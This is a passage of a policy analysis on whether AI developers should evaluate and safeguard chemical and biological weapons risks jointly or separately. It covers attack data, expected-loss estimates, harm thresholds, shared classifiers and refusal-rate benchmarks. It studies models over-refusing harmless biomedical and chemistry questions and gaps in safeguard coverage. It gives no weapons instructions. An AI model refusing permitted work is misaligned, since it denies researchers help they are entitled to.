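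Most biological plots on record involve toxins, which behave like chemicals, rather than the agents behind the severity argument. Toxins account for just over half of the biological events in START's database, and every biological attack or attempt since 2011 has used one. In a separate START database of 71 purely criminal events, mostly from 2014 to 2023, every biological case involved a toxin, usually ricin. Chemical criminal attacks again outnumbered biological ones, 39 to 9.

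The frequency of chemical attacks has less obvious implications for AI. Binder finds that non-state attackers generally lack significant chemical or biological skills. He identifies 12 individuals whose plots each killed at least five people, 203 in all. All 12 had criminal motives, and only one is known to have had an advanced education. A model that supplies expertise adds little to attacks that people already commit without it. But unskilled attackers could also gain the most from good advice if they wanted to attempt something more ambitious. Past attacks do not show which effect matters more, because nearly all of them predate capable models.

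Ideologically motivated events have generally declined since about 2000, and no year since 2017 has had more than ten. But at least 43 percent of recorded attacks took place during an active insurgency, and Binder thinks insurgents have become more sophisticated in their use of chemicals over the past 40 years. Insurgent groups often have more money and a safer place to work than terrorist cells. Studies that recruit students to play lone attackers provide little evidence of how much a model would help an insurgent group.

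### Weighing frequency against severity

Expected loss is the chance of an attack in a given year multiplied by the deaths it would cause, which gives the average number of deaths per year over a long period. The figures below are assumptions chosen to make the comparison easy to follow.

| Type of attack | Assumed chance per year | Assumed deaths | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 50% | 20 | 10 |
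| Biological, not contagious | 5% | 20 | 1 |
| Biological, contagious | 0.1% | 100,000 | 100 |

On these assumptions, the chemical attack is 500 times as likely as the contagious one, but the contagious attack accounts for ten times as many expected deaths. The contagious attack would kill nobody in 999 years out of 1,000. The estimate of chemical deaths is fairly close to the historical record, since Binder's count of 546 deaths over 35 years comes to about 16 a year. The contagious estimate has no such support, because no attack of that kind happened in that period.

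Changing that unsupported probability can reverse the ranking. At 0.01 percent a year the two risks are equal, and below that chemistry is worse. A few decades of observation can't distinguish a yearly chance of one in 1,000 from one in 20,000. The ranking can also reverse if chemical attacks have a rare and very deadly form of their own. Tin and colleagues point out that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency treats an attack on a chemical plant or store as a serious threat. Including a 1 percent yearly chance of a release that killed 10,000 people would add 100 expected deaths a year to the chemical total, enough to put chemistry slightly ahead.

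A developer, however, needs to know how much its model changes each risk. Suppose a model raises the yearly chance of a chemical attack from 50 to 60 percent, which adds two expected deaths. It would add as many by raising the chance of a contagious attack from 0.1 to 0.102 percent, a change far too small for any study to detect. This is a strong reason to test biology carefully. But if the model gives no help with contagious agents, it adds nothing to the biological risk, however severe a pandemic would be, and the two expected deaths from chemistry are the whole increase. Evaluators can use severity to decide how much weight to give a biological result, but not to predict that result or the result of a chemical test.

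### From a test result to an estimate of risk

The most detailed public attempt to do this calculation with evidence is *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. It estimates what a given test result would imply for one threat, an epidemic that a "lone wolf" starts on purpose. A lone wolf here means one to five people acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation, and an epidemic means a contagious disease that causes more than 10,000 additional deaths within three years. The model excludes anthrax, state programmes and groups as large as Aum Shinrikyo.

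Righetti first imagines a test result. In a controlled trial, access to an AI system enables an additional 10 percent of people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza. The system also helps people write attack plans that an expert panel judges satisfactory. He then combines six quantities:

- the number of people at each level of training;
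- the share of them who could make the virus;
- the share whom the authorities would still catch or stop;
- the share who would try in a given year;
- the chance that an attack would grow into an epidemic;
- the deaths that would follow.

He draws the values from case studies, expert interviews, a forecasting survey and comparisons with other kinds of rare event. Under the imagined result, the share of the science graduates who could make the virus rises from about 1 percent to 11 percent. He also assumes more of these graduates would try.

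Righetti estimates that without the AI system, such an epidemic has a 0.15 percent chance of occurring each year, and expected deaths are 2,000 a year. With the system and no new safeguards, the chance rises to 1 percent and expected deaths to 14,000. He values the additional 12,000 deaths a year at about $100 billion. If AI also helped attackers identify new viruses capable of causing an epidemic, expected deaths could reach 50,000. Multiplying his central estimates does not give exactly these totals, probably because the totals summarise simulations over wide ranges of values.

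His 90 percent intervals for expected deaths a year are very wide and overlap, running from 1,200 to 305,000 with the AI system and from 146 to 35,000 without it. The comparison still has some value because he uses the same chance of an attack becoming an epidemic, and the same death toll if it does, in both scenarios, so a mistake in either would move both totals together. The sevenfold increase depends mainly on who could make a virus and who would try, both of which are hard to estimate.

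Six subject experts and five "superforecasters" (people with a strong record in forecasting) reviewed the work and gave their own estimates. Their median chance of an epidemic rose from 0.1 to 0.6 percent a year, and their median for expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000. The agreement with Righetti's estimates is encouraging, but the reviewers were assessing his analysis when they gave their numbers, which may have drawn them towards his. The historical record is of little use in checking these estimates, because 35 years without such an epidemic would have been about 95 percent likely if the true chance were 0.15 percent a year, and still about 70 percent likely if it were 1 percent. Righetti notes that experts using similar models of nuclear terrorism have reached very different conclusions, and he provides a web version of his model so that readers can substitute their own assumptions.

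The method could work for chemistry, but it would need different numbers. A chemical version would leave out the chance of an epidemic and replace the epidemic's death toll with the number of people a release could reach. It would also need its own estimates of how many people have the skill, how many would try, and how often the authorities would stop them. The same ten-point gain in a trial would imply a very different number of deaths. If each chemical attack killed 20 people, a model would have to cause 600 more attacks every year to match Righetti's 12,000 additional deaths. START has recorded about 237 chemical attacks and attempts in 35 years. Based on expected deaths, biology deserves the larger share of the testing effort unless Righetti's probabilities are far too high.

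### Where the harm floor leaves chemistry

Expected loss counts every death equally, whether in a large attack or a small one. Companies and lawmakers instead tend to set a minimum level of harm and ignore anything below it. Depending on where they set that minimum, chemical weapons may not count at all.

OpenAI sets a high floor for severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It says its safeguards also address many lesser harms, so its models may still refuse to help with a chemical attack below that floor. Its highest capability threshold uses a biological standard, a new threat as severe as the most dangerous class of biological agents, which OpenAI says could kill millions.

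Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has one threshold for existing chemical and biological weapons and another for novel ones. The threshold for novel weapons concerns events with consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse. It nominally covers chemical weapons but excludes nearly all of them, because a poison that cannot spread from person to person would have to reach an implausible number of people to qualify. For existing weapons, the policy gives no number, only the the phrase "serious potential for catastrophic damages". Whether a nerve agent qualifies depends on how the company interprets "catastrophic", which it uses elsewhere in the policy for existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems.

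The legal thresholds are much lower. California's SB 53, as enacted and reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers any single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage or losses. New York's RAISE Act, as worded in the New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026), uses the same figures and takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *Guide to the RAISE Act*, an earlier version of the New York bill set the threshold at 100 people, matching the 100 casualties in Gupta and colleagues' study for Amazon.

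Two imaginary attacks show the effect. In the first, a chemical release kills 20 people and seriously injures 200. In the second, a disease kills 10,000.

| Harm floor | Chemical release | Epidemic |
|---|---|---|
| California and New York: more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage | Above | Above |
| Amazon study: at least 100 casualties | Above, if casualties include the injured | Above |
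| OpenAI: thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Below | Above |
| Anthropic, for novel weapons: comparable to COVID-19 or worse | Below | Below |

The chemical release counts under the two statutes and in the Amazon study, but not under either company's stated floor. A developer who uses the companies' higher floors can reasonably conclude that chemistry matters little. A developer who uses the lower floors would disagree, even with identical test results and identical estimates of how likely each attack was.

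A floor also weakens the frequency argument, because most attacks are small. Only 65 of the 284 attacks and attempts in START's database are known to have killed anyone through the material itself. Tin and colleagues' average chemical event, with about 2 deaths and 17 injuries, falls below even the lowest floor. A hundred attacks that each killed 20 people and injured no one else would kill 2,000 in total, but none would reach California's or New York's threshold for deaths and injuries. Anyone who wants evaluators to test the likelier attacks therefore needs to show how often chemical attacks exceed the chosen floor, not just how often they occur.

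An attack that causes too few casualties to meet a harm threshold can still qualify through economic damage, depending on how the threshold is worded. Tin and colleagues describe the economic, social and political disruption from the 2001 anthrax letters as enormous, although the casualties were few compared with an epidemic. OpenAI counts economic damage in general, so lost trade and closed workplaces could be enough to meet its threshold. The California and New York statutes count only property damage or loss. A frightening but small biological attack might therefore do great economic harm and still fall below the threshold in both states.

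The statutes also set conditions other than size. For a case involving a CBRN weapon to count, the model must provide "expert-level assistance" and contribute materially to the harm, and the definition excludes information publicly accessible in a similar form from another source. This exclusion could rule out many attacks with ordinary industrial chemicals, in which the attacker needs little advice, but would be less likely to rule out a case in which a model helped someone through the difficult production of a nerve agent.

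Anthropic says that it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and addresses statutory definitions, such as California's, in separate compliance documents. A company's legal duties can therefore cover many chemical attacks that its voluntary policy does not. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they assess whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk as the statute defines it. That definition includes a chemical attack that harms 60 people, but a policy threshold set at pandemic-scale harm gives a developer no reason to look for that risk.

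## What chemistry and biology share: toxins, laboratory methods and safeguards

Chemical and biological weapons require different skills and can cause harm on very different scales, but developers have reasons beyond convenience to assess them together, and anyone proposing separate assessments has to address those reasons. Some dangerous substances belong to both fields. Chemists and biologists also share many working methods, so a model that helps one may well help the other, and the same filters and access rules can guard against misuse in both fields.

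### Toxins and the two conventions

The Biological Weapons Convention, agreed in 1972, and the Chemical Weapons Convention, agreed about twenty years later, both cover toxins. The chemical treaty also lists two toxins, ricin and the shellfish poison saxitoxin, among its most tightly controlled chemicals. A state that stockpiled ricin as a weapon would break both treaties, but only the chemical treaty has inspectors who could investigate.

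Chemistry and biology increasingly overlap, a trend that the OPCW's scientific advisers call "convergence". A working group of the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board reported on it in 2014. Manufacturers use microbes and enzymes to make chemicals, while chemists can synthesise molecules that used to come only from living things. The synthetic DNA that biologists order is also a product of chemistry. On this view, the line between chemical and biological risk is left over from how universities organise their departments, and evaluators who insist on it will waste time arguing about which side a substance falls on.

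An evaluator who classifies every toxin as biological could also get a misleading result. If a model is good at chemistry and poor at biology, the evaluator might question it about small toxic molecules, which a chemist can study without growing anything, and then report a biological danger. Existing tests classify toxins this way. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) counts both protein toxins and small-molecule toxins as biological agents. The benchmark, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, has 542 prompts for checking which biological requests a model refuses.

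Toxins account for just over half of the biological events in START's database, so the overlap is too large to ignore. Governments faced the same overlap in the treaties. They let toxins fall under both conventions and kept separate rules for everything else, and few people have trouble classifying chlorine as chemical and smallpox as biological. Evaluators could likewise ask their toxin questions once and count the answers towards both verdicts. If a model crossed the threshold only on toxins, they would give that as the reason in both reports.

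### Three cases on the boundary

How a toxin, a non-contagious bacterium and a contagious virus should be grouped depends on why anyone is grouping them.

| | Toxin (ricin, botulinum toxin) | Non-contagious bacterium (anthrax) | Contagious virus (smallpox) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Both | Biological | Biological |
| Skills to produce it | A biologist's or a chemist's, depending on the toxin | A biologist's | A biologist's |
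| Multiplies inside the victim | No | Yes | Yes |
| Spreads from person to person | No | Not normally | Yes |
| Main limit on casualties | How many people the release reaches | How many people the release reaches | Immunity, behaviour and the public response |

Anthrax has to be grown in a laboratory, as smallpox does, but its casualties depend mainly on how much is released, as with nerve agents, because it rarely spreads between people. Toxins harm people in the way chemicals do, but Aum Shinrikyo had to grow bacteria to try to make botulinum toxin. Of these agents, only smallpox falls on the biological side in every row of the table.

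This suggests dividing the risks by contagiousness instead. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which researches pandemics and biological weapons, came close to doing so in 2024. The US AI Safety Institute, a government body, had asked for advice on "chem-bio AI models", meaning specialised tools that analyse or design chemical and biological structures. The centre's *Response to AISI's RFI on Safety Considerations* (2024) made recommendations only for biological models. Like Pannu and colleagues, whose work it cites, the centre wanted evaluators to start with the capabilities that could lead to a pandemic, since nobody could test for every harmful one. Ricin and anthrax would both be low priorities under this approach.

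One could go further and use three categories: poisons that cannot reproduce, living agents that do not spread between people, and contagious agents. For a developer setting a harm floor, this would work better than the usual division between chemical and biological weapons, because contagiousness is what makes the worst attacks so much worse. It is less useful for testing what a model can do, because an agent's contagiousness has little to do with the skills a user lacks. A model that could explain why a bacterial culture keeps dying would help with both anthrax and plague, although only plague readily spreads between people.

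There is also no obvious reason to stop at three. Working with viruses takes different training from working with bacteria, as Aum Shinrikyo found when it put a virologist in charge of growing bacteria. Industrial chemicals and nerve agents make such different demands that they could be separated too. A critic of splitting can fairly ask why chemistry and biology should get separate verdicts when these other pairs do not.

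Testing more categories separately raises the chance of a false alarm. Suppose a human study has a 5 percent chance of finding uplift where there is none. With two independent studies, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95², or about 10 percent. It rises to about 14 percent with three studies and about 40 percent with ten. Evaluators can guard against this by demanding stronger evidence in each category, but they then need more participants and experts, and Gupta and colleagues already had trouble recruiting for four domains.

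A division is therefore worthwhile only if a model could plausibly do well on one side and badly on the other, and if the developer would act differently as a result. Separating chemistry from biology meets both conditions, since the two require different laboratory skills and safeguards would have to restrict different subjects. Whether an agent is contagious matters for how the developer would act, but much less for whether a model's performance would differ. An evaluator could record results for contagious agents separately within the biological assessment without running another study.

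### Working methods and AI skills

Another argument for assessing the two fields together is that chemists and biologists do similar work. Both search the literature, follow protocols, work out why experiments failed and interpret data from instruments, including some that both fields use, such as mass spectrometers. A general-purpose model that gets better at reading papers or analysing data should therefore get better at both subjects. If its abilities in the two rise together, a developer may pay twice as much for two assessments and learn little more than it would from one.

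AI companies market their models on this assumption. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind* presents a restricted model for life science research that combines better use of software tools with a deeper understanding of chemistry, protein engineering and genomics. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes using the company's Mythos and Opus models for both protein design and analytical chemistry. Drug development needs both, so a developer who wants to sell to pharmaceutical companies has good reason to improve the two skills together.

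Chemistry and biology share some skills more closely than others. Searching the literature is much the same task in both fields, so a single test might cover both. Interpreting data overlaps less. A chemist may need to identify a compound from its spectrum, while a biologist may need to spot contamination in a microscope image. Text-only tests would miss both abilities, so both fields need tests with images and data files, but a good score on spectra is weak evidence of skill in microscopy. Troubleshooting overlaps least, because so much of it depends on whether the material is alive.

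Chemistry and biology share methods most clearly in molecular design, and the best-known warning about it comes from chemistry. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues published the search for poisons that Chaudhry and Klein describe. Their drug-discovery software normally favoured molecules predicted to make safe medicines, and the team reversed the safety criterion. They did this for a Swiss conference on how advances in chemistry and biology affect the two weapons conventions, and they made none of the molecules. The study is now mostly of historical interest, because it predates ChatGPT and the people running the specialised software were already experts. But its lesson also applies to biology, because protein-design software works towards a goal that its user chooses.

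However, a model may not be equally good at two tasks that use the same method. The Johns Hopkins centre describes a test by the developers of ESM3, an AI model that works with the sequences, structures and functions of proteins. They trained one version on all their data and another without sequences related to potentially concerning viral proteins, then compared how well the two predicted the effects of mutations on proteins. Excluding the sequences made the model worse at this for viral proteins but did not unduly harm its performance on other proteins. Although the task was the same, the model's ability depended on what it had learned about each kind of protein.

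ESM3 is a specialised model, and it may be harder to keep knowledge of one subject out of a chatbot trained on a vast range of text. But if a model's ability can vary this much between two groups of proteins, it can presumably vary between growing a virus and synthesising a nerve agent. Evaluators would have to measure both to find out whether it does.

Chemistry and biology could share much of the work of building the tests. The Johns Hopkins centre recommends reusing benchmarks that developers already run to show how good their models are, since the abilities that make a biological model useful often overlap with those that make it dangerous. A model that predicts which variants of a pathogen will escape a vaccine could help a vaccine designer or an attacker. Chemistry has the same overlap, so a drug company's test of how well a model predicts toxicity could also serve as a safety test.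 The two fields would then follow the same procedure with different questions, and each would get its own result.

### One set of safeguards for both fields

The practical case for a joint approach is strongest once a developer has decided to protect a model. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, uses a shared system. Its main protection is a set of classifiers that check both user requests and the model's outputs. Anthropic creates training examples for the classifiers from a "constitution", a set of rules it writes to describe which content to allow and which to block. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that when a classifier detects a restricted topic, the system passes the request to a less capable model, a step Anthropic calls a fallback.

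The classifier for biology also covers much of chemistry. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* lists toxicology, drug design and molecular design under biology, alongside virology. It has separate entries for cybersecurity, attempts to copy the model and some kinds of AI development, but none for chemistry. Blocked requests in biology, chemistry and the life sciences all go to the same fallback model, Opus 5. According to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*, the launch safeguards rerouted questions about both biological and chemical research, and AI researchers quickly objected.

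Companies also tend to vet professional users from both fields through one programme. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* directs scientists who want the model's advanced capabilities to the Life Sciences Verification Program. Through *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, OpenAI offers vetted organisations its main models for biological and life science work, and asks applicants about their organisation and what they plan to do. It also restricts GPT‑Rosalind to eligible organisations. The same staff can check that an applicant is a genuine laboratory with proper security whether it studies enzymes or solvents.

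Splitting such a system would have drawbacks. Suppose a developer replaced one classifier with two, one for each field, and each wrongly stopped 1 percent of harmless requests. Nobody knows in advance which field a message belongs to, so both classifiers would have to check every message. If their mistakes were unrelated, together they would stop 1 − 0.99², or about 2 percent, of harmless requests. Two narrower classifiers might each be more accurate than a single broad one, which would lower that figure, but the developer would still have to build, test and update both. A drug company might have to apply for access twice. Toxins could also be left out of both systems if each team assumed the other was covering them.

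These are good reasons to share classifiers, access checks and staff. Some other safeguards, such as excluding training data, are harder to share. ESM3's developers made it less capable with viruses by excluding viral data, which would not reduce its ability to help with poisons. A developer who wanted the same protection in chemistry would need chemists to decide what to exclude.

### What refusals cost chemists and biologists

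Safeguards also stop people with legitimate questions, and a shared safeguard can impose costs on one field because of a danger in the other. Measuring this requires two numbers, the share of dangerous requests that a model refuses and the share of harmless ones that it answers. BioTIER provides both for biology. Its prompts, which 15 specialists with doctorates wrote by hand, fall into three groups:

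- 249 on the highest-risk topics, which models should refuse for nearly everyone;
- 149 on research that someone could misuse, which models should refuse for the public but allow for verified scientists;
- 144 on harmless biology, including questions that come close to a dangerous topic, which models should always answer.

Marshall and colleagues ran each prompt ten times on each of 52 models. They counted a response as a refusal if the developer's filter blocked it or at least two of three other models classified it as withholding what the user had asked for. The share of dangerous requests refused ranged from 5.6 to 96.4 percent across models. Most models answered more than 98 percent of the harmless questions, but the most cautious models answered fewer. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which refused the largest share of dangerous requests, also refused 23.7 percent of the harmless ones, mostly those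 close to a dangerous topic. The scores measure only whether a model answered, so a wrong or useless answer to a dangerous question counts the same as an accurate one.

A model can refuse more dangerous requests without doing much worse on harmless ones. When Marshall and colleagues retested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in July 2026, it refused 73.5 percent of the dangerous requests, up from 45.5 percent in the first run, while its score on harmless questions changed by no more than about two points. Two of the other three models they retested had become more permissive over the same period, so a refusal rate can be out of date within weeks.

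Fable 5 refused harmless questions much more often, because Anthropic intentionally launched it with almost all biology queries blocked. The company said the alternative was to delay the release for everyone by weeks or months. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) tested the model on eight medical benchmarks before Anthropic narrowed the filter. The model refused at least 8 percent of the questions on each of six benchmarks.

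| Benchmark | Subject | Questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| RareBench | Diagnosing rare diseases | 99.4% |
| PathVQA | Images of diseased tissue | 41.5% |
| PubMedQA | Findings of biomedical papers | 20.0% |
| MedQA | US medical licensing questions | 17.4% |
| MedXpertQA, text | Specialist medical exams | 12.4% |
| MedXpertQA, images | Specialist medical images | 8.0% |

Three other models, two of them earlier Claude models, refused none of the RareBench questions and at most 0.4 percent on the other text benchmarks. On MedQA, 92.3 percent of Fable 5's refusals concerned the basic science that medical students learn first, compared with 45.1 percent of the questions it answered. Many of the refused questions with images concerned mechanisms in the body, such as how drugs act on receptors. Biology and chemistry overlap in this area, so a broad biology filter may be even more likely to block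 a pharmacologist's questions than a practising doctor's.

Okonkwo and colleagues found no sign that a fallback model had answered any of the 1,945 refused questions, probably because they used the developer interface, where customers have to set up the fallback themselves. In Anthropic's own apps, where the fallback is on by default, a user would usually have received an answer from a weaker model. Anthropic updated the classifier in August 2026 and says this cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85 percent in its own tests. Everyday health questions and clinical work benefited most. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained restricted, so the company still did not recommend Fable 5 for professional biology or drug development.

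A high refusal rate can also give a misleading impression of safety. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 141 protein-design requests. The team, from the company Applied Scientific Intelligence, had run into inconsistent refusals in its own research. The requests came in matched sets of three that differed mainly in the target protein: a harmless human protein, one from a fairly dangerous microbe, or one in a "dual-use" group that included toxins. The models' overall refusal rates ranged from under 1 percent to about 95 percent.

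The team then measured how well each model distinguished the groups, using a statistic called Youden's J:

J = share of dual-use requests refused − share of harmless requests refused.

A model that refuses everything or nothing scores 0, and one that refuses every dual-use request and nothing else scores 1. Grok 4.20 had the best score, 0.787, although six models refused more requests overall. A model that refused about 95 percent of all requests could score little more than 0.15. J also has a weakness, because it counts every refusal of a dual-use request as correct. In one such request, a scientist wants a protein that binds to a bacterial toxin, and that protein could be a first step towards a treatment.

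Published refusal rates are much scarcer for chemistry. Weidener and colleagues mention Noever and McKee's test of four models on questions about controlled substances, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 73 percent and Mistral's model tried to answer every question. Because the questions were about drugs and the models have since been replaced, these figures cannot be compared with those for biology. Anthropic says that, as of September 2026, its false-positive rates are lowest for biology and two other categories, but it gives no figures and no separate rate for chemistry. It cites these low rates to explain why it charges for requests that the biology classifier blocks before the model has answered. It does not charge for requests blocked this way in cybersecurity. A medicinal chemist whose question triggers the biology classifier is presumably charged as well.

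Some of the burden depends on who can apply for an exemption. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial aims. The company considers biosafety and security controls, among other things, before granting access. A vaccine laboratory will have biosafety controls. A company that makes pesticides or industrial coatings may have strict chemical safety rules but no reason to have a biosafety officer, and it may not count as a life science organisation. Its chemists could face the same filter as the biologists but have less chance of an exemption.

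Toxicologists are in a particularly difficult position because they need to discuss poisons to do their jobs. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure whose developers isolated toxic components of snake venom. If a model were dangerous only because of its skill with viruses, blocking that kind of work would do little to reduce the risk.

### Separate verdicts behind shared safeguards

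A developer can avoid some of these drawbacks by keeping one system and using separate verdicts to decide how strictly to treat each subject. The classifier would still check every message, but it would also label each one by field, and the label would determine how the message is handled. The table shows one way to do this for professional questions. In every case, the developer would still refuse direct requests for help with a weapon.

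| Verdict on the model | Virology | Chemical synthesis | Toxicology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above threshold in biology only | Vetted users | Open | Vetted users if the toxin results contributed |
| Above threshold in chemistry only | Open | Vetted users | Vetted users if the toxin results contributed |
| Above threshold in both | Vetted users | Vetted users | Vetted users if the toxin results contributed |
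| Below threshold in both | Open | Open | Open |

Current systems already make distinctions of this kind. Anthropic's August update unblocked health questions but left virology blocked. Marshall and colleagues propose one framework with different rules for each of BioTIER's three groups of prompts. It also tags pathogens and toxins on official control lists, so a developer could restrict these even for verified researchers. They acknowledge that vetting is hard, since people can share their credentials and proof of identity does not establish someone's intentions. Those problems arise however a developer groups the risks.

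Separate verdicts would increase the cost of testing, but the developer would not have to pay for two sets of protections. Separate verdicts would also make it easier to see when protections against one type of weapon are weaker than a shared label suggests. When Anthropic introduced stronger safeguards with Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it described them as covering all CBRN weapons, but said that biological weapons were a major initial focus of both the tests and the protections. That priority was reasonable given how severe a pandemic could be, but it means outsiders cannot assume the chemical protections were equally thorough.

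BioTIER shows that an overall score can easily hide such a gap. One high-risk topic accounted for 42 to 45 percent of the mistakes made by each of the four models that refused the most dangerous requests. Most of the 52 models answered every question on it. BioTIER found this only because it scored each topic separately, and it withholds the topic's name for safety reasons. If an overall score can hide a gap this large within biology, a test with no questions about nerve agents cannot find one in chemistry.

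SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* lists chemical, radiological and nuclear topics among its planned additions. Developers have already begun to report BioTIER scores for new models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, gives a refusal rate of 64.6 percent on the dangerous prompts, the second highest of 13 models. Apart from the toxin questions, that score is evidence only about biology, even if the same classifier also handles chemistry.

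## How AI developers and laws group the risks

In published policies, AI developers set out how they group weapons, what they will test, and what they will do if a model proves dangerous. OpenAI and Anthropic both started with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons as one group and later narrowed it to chemical and biological weapons. Lawmakers have kept the CBRN grouping. These labels are a poor guide to what a threshold covers, because a threshold named after two or four types of weapon may describe only one in practice.

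### OpenAI's move from four weapons to two

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, grouped chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks into one category. OpenAI planned to rate each category of risk before and after safeguards.

The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April 2025, replaced the CBRN category with a tracked category called "Biological and Chemical" and moved nuclear and radiological capabilities into a new class, "research categories". For tracked categories, OpenAI sets thresholds, tests each major new model against them and prepares safeguards for models that cross them. For research categories, it promises only to study the threat, work on ways of measuring it and publish summaries where feasible. OpenAI therefore no longer promises to determine how much its models could help someone build nuclear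 or radiological weapons, though it still trains them to refuse high-risk questions on the subject and tests those refusals.

OpenAI's 2025 announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework*, lists five criteria that a risk must meet before the company tracks it. Meta's policy partly inspired these criteria.

| Criterion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Plausible | There is an identifiable path from the AI capability to severe harm |
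| Measurable | OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely follow the potential for that harm |
| Severe | At least one plausible scenario reaches OpenAI's definition of severe harm |
| Net new | Without frontier AI, the tools of 2021 could not produce the same outcome at that scale, at that cost or in the hands of that attacker |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to prevent it once the event has occurred |

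OpenAI's explanation for nuclear weapons mostly concerns measurement, though it does not go through the criteria one by one. The basics of nuclear weapon design are public, but much of the expertise needed to build a working weapon is classified. Evaluators without security clearance cannot write questions about classified material or check the answers. If a model produced classified information, they might not be allowed to keep the result. OpenAI concluded that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting.

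OpenAI's other reason for the move was that an attacker also needs fissile material, specialised equipment and ballistics. These physical requirements bear on how plausible an attack is. Severity was not a reason for the move. OpenAI expects nuclear risks to be much more severe than radiological ones, so it gives priority to nuclear research.

The case for moving radiological weapons is weaker. A dirty bomb requires neither fissile material nor a secret design, so OpenAI's two main reasons barely apply to it. The company calls radiological risks "related but distinct" and says that its nuclear work informs its work on them. It could have argued that a dirty bomb would rarely cause enough harm to count as severe, but it did not. The Amazon study measured ordinary participants' planning for radiological attacks and nuclear smuggling. Evaluators can therefore study parts of both pathways openly,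 even if they cannot study all of nuclear weapons development that way.

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects to the criteria because the framework applies only to specific, named and measurable dangers that meet all five. Nuclear weapons illustrate his point, because a risk that is hard to measure loses its threshold however severe it is. OpenAI would answer that a threshold is little use if nobody can test it, and that a research category at least commits the company to looking for better tests.

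Chemical and biological risks were left sharing a category when OpenAI removed radiological and nuclear risks from CBRN. OpenAI's explanation for the change does not depend on chemical and biological weapons being alike.

### Would chemistry qualify by itself?

OpenAI applied its criteria to biological and chemical risks together. Chemical weapons alone would easily meet three of them, because Aum Shinrikyo's attacks make the path to harm plausible, evaluators can test most chemistry without a security clearance, and a poison injures people at once.

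The other two criteria, that a risk be severe and net new, are harder to meet together. OpenAI sets a high threshold for severe harm, and Aum Shinrikyo's sarin attacks killed far too few people to reach it by deaths alone. A release from a large industrial site might cause more harm, but misusing chemicals already on site takes little expertise and was possible with the tools of 2021, so the chemical attacks most likely to be severe may not be net new. AI would add more to other chemical attacks, but those may fall below the severity threshold.

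A skilled and well-supplied group might still meet both conditions, and OpenAI defines "net new" broadly enough to include a familiar outcome if AI puts it within reach of a new kind of attacker. But a company that assessed chemical risks separately could reasonably decide that they did not qualify, and move them to the research categories as well.

Keeping biological and chemical risks in one category has a real advantage, because it gives chemical risks a threshold they might not qualify for alone. Anyone who wants OpenAI to split the category would therefore have to ask for a chemical threshold with its own minimum level of harm, or risk ending up with no chemical threshold. The advantage is limited, though, because a threshold protects people only if someone tests models against it, and OpenAI gives biological tests priority.

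### What OpenAI's thresholds cover

The "Biological and Chemical" category has two thresholds. A model reaches the one called High if it gives novices (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. The baseline for comparison is someone with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. A model that gives this help with only biological or only chemical threats still reaches High.

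A model can reach Critical in two ways. The first is to enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI's example is an agent comparable to those in the most dangerous class recognised by the CDC, the US public health agency. The second is to carry out the whole production of a regulated or new biological threat without human help when connected to laboratory tools. A new chemical could in principle qualify under the first route. The second covers only biological threats, so a model that could produce a known nerve agent entirely by itself would not reach Critical this way.

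OpenAI requires security controls for a High model, and safeguards against misuse before the model is released. For a Critical model, it says it will halt further development until it has specified safeguards good enough for that level. The same degree of automation could therefore halt a model's development if it occurred in one field but not if it occurred in the other.

Automated tests have preset scores that suggest a model may have crossed a threshold, but no formula turns these scores into a verdict. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, considers the results with any other evidence and can ask for deeper studies. It then makes a recommendation to the company's leadership, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. The group could look at chemistry separately, but the public receives one verdict on biological and chemical risks together.

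GPT-5's classification shows how little such a label may reveal. In the model's system card, the safety report that accompanies a release, OpenAI treated GPT-5's reasoning version as High in the "Biological and Chemical domain" as a precaution, because it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice "create severe biological harm", its stated threshold for High. That threshold doesn't mention chemical harm, although the category covers it. A year later, in the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company again used a combined category, treating all three models in a new family as High in "Biological and Chemical risk".

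Like any combined rating for biology and chemistry, "High" does not show which field is responsible. It can also mean only that the company could not rule the danger out. This ambiguity hardly matters to a member of the public as long as the safeguards work, but it matters more to a chemical company seeking access or an official deciding where to send chemical weapons specialists.

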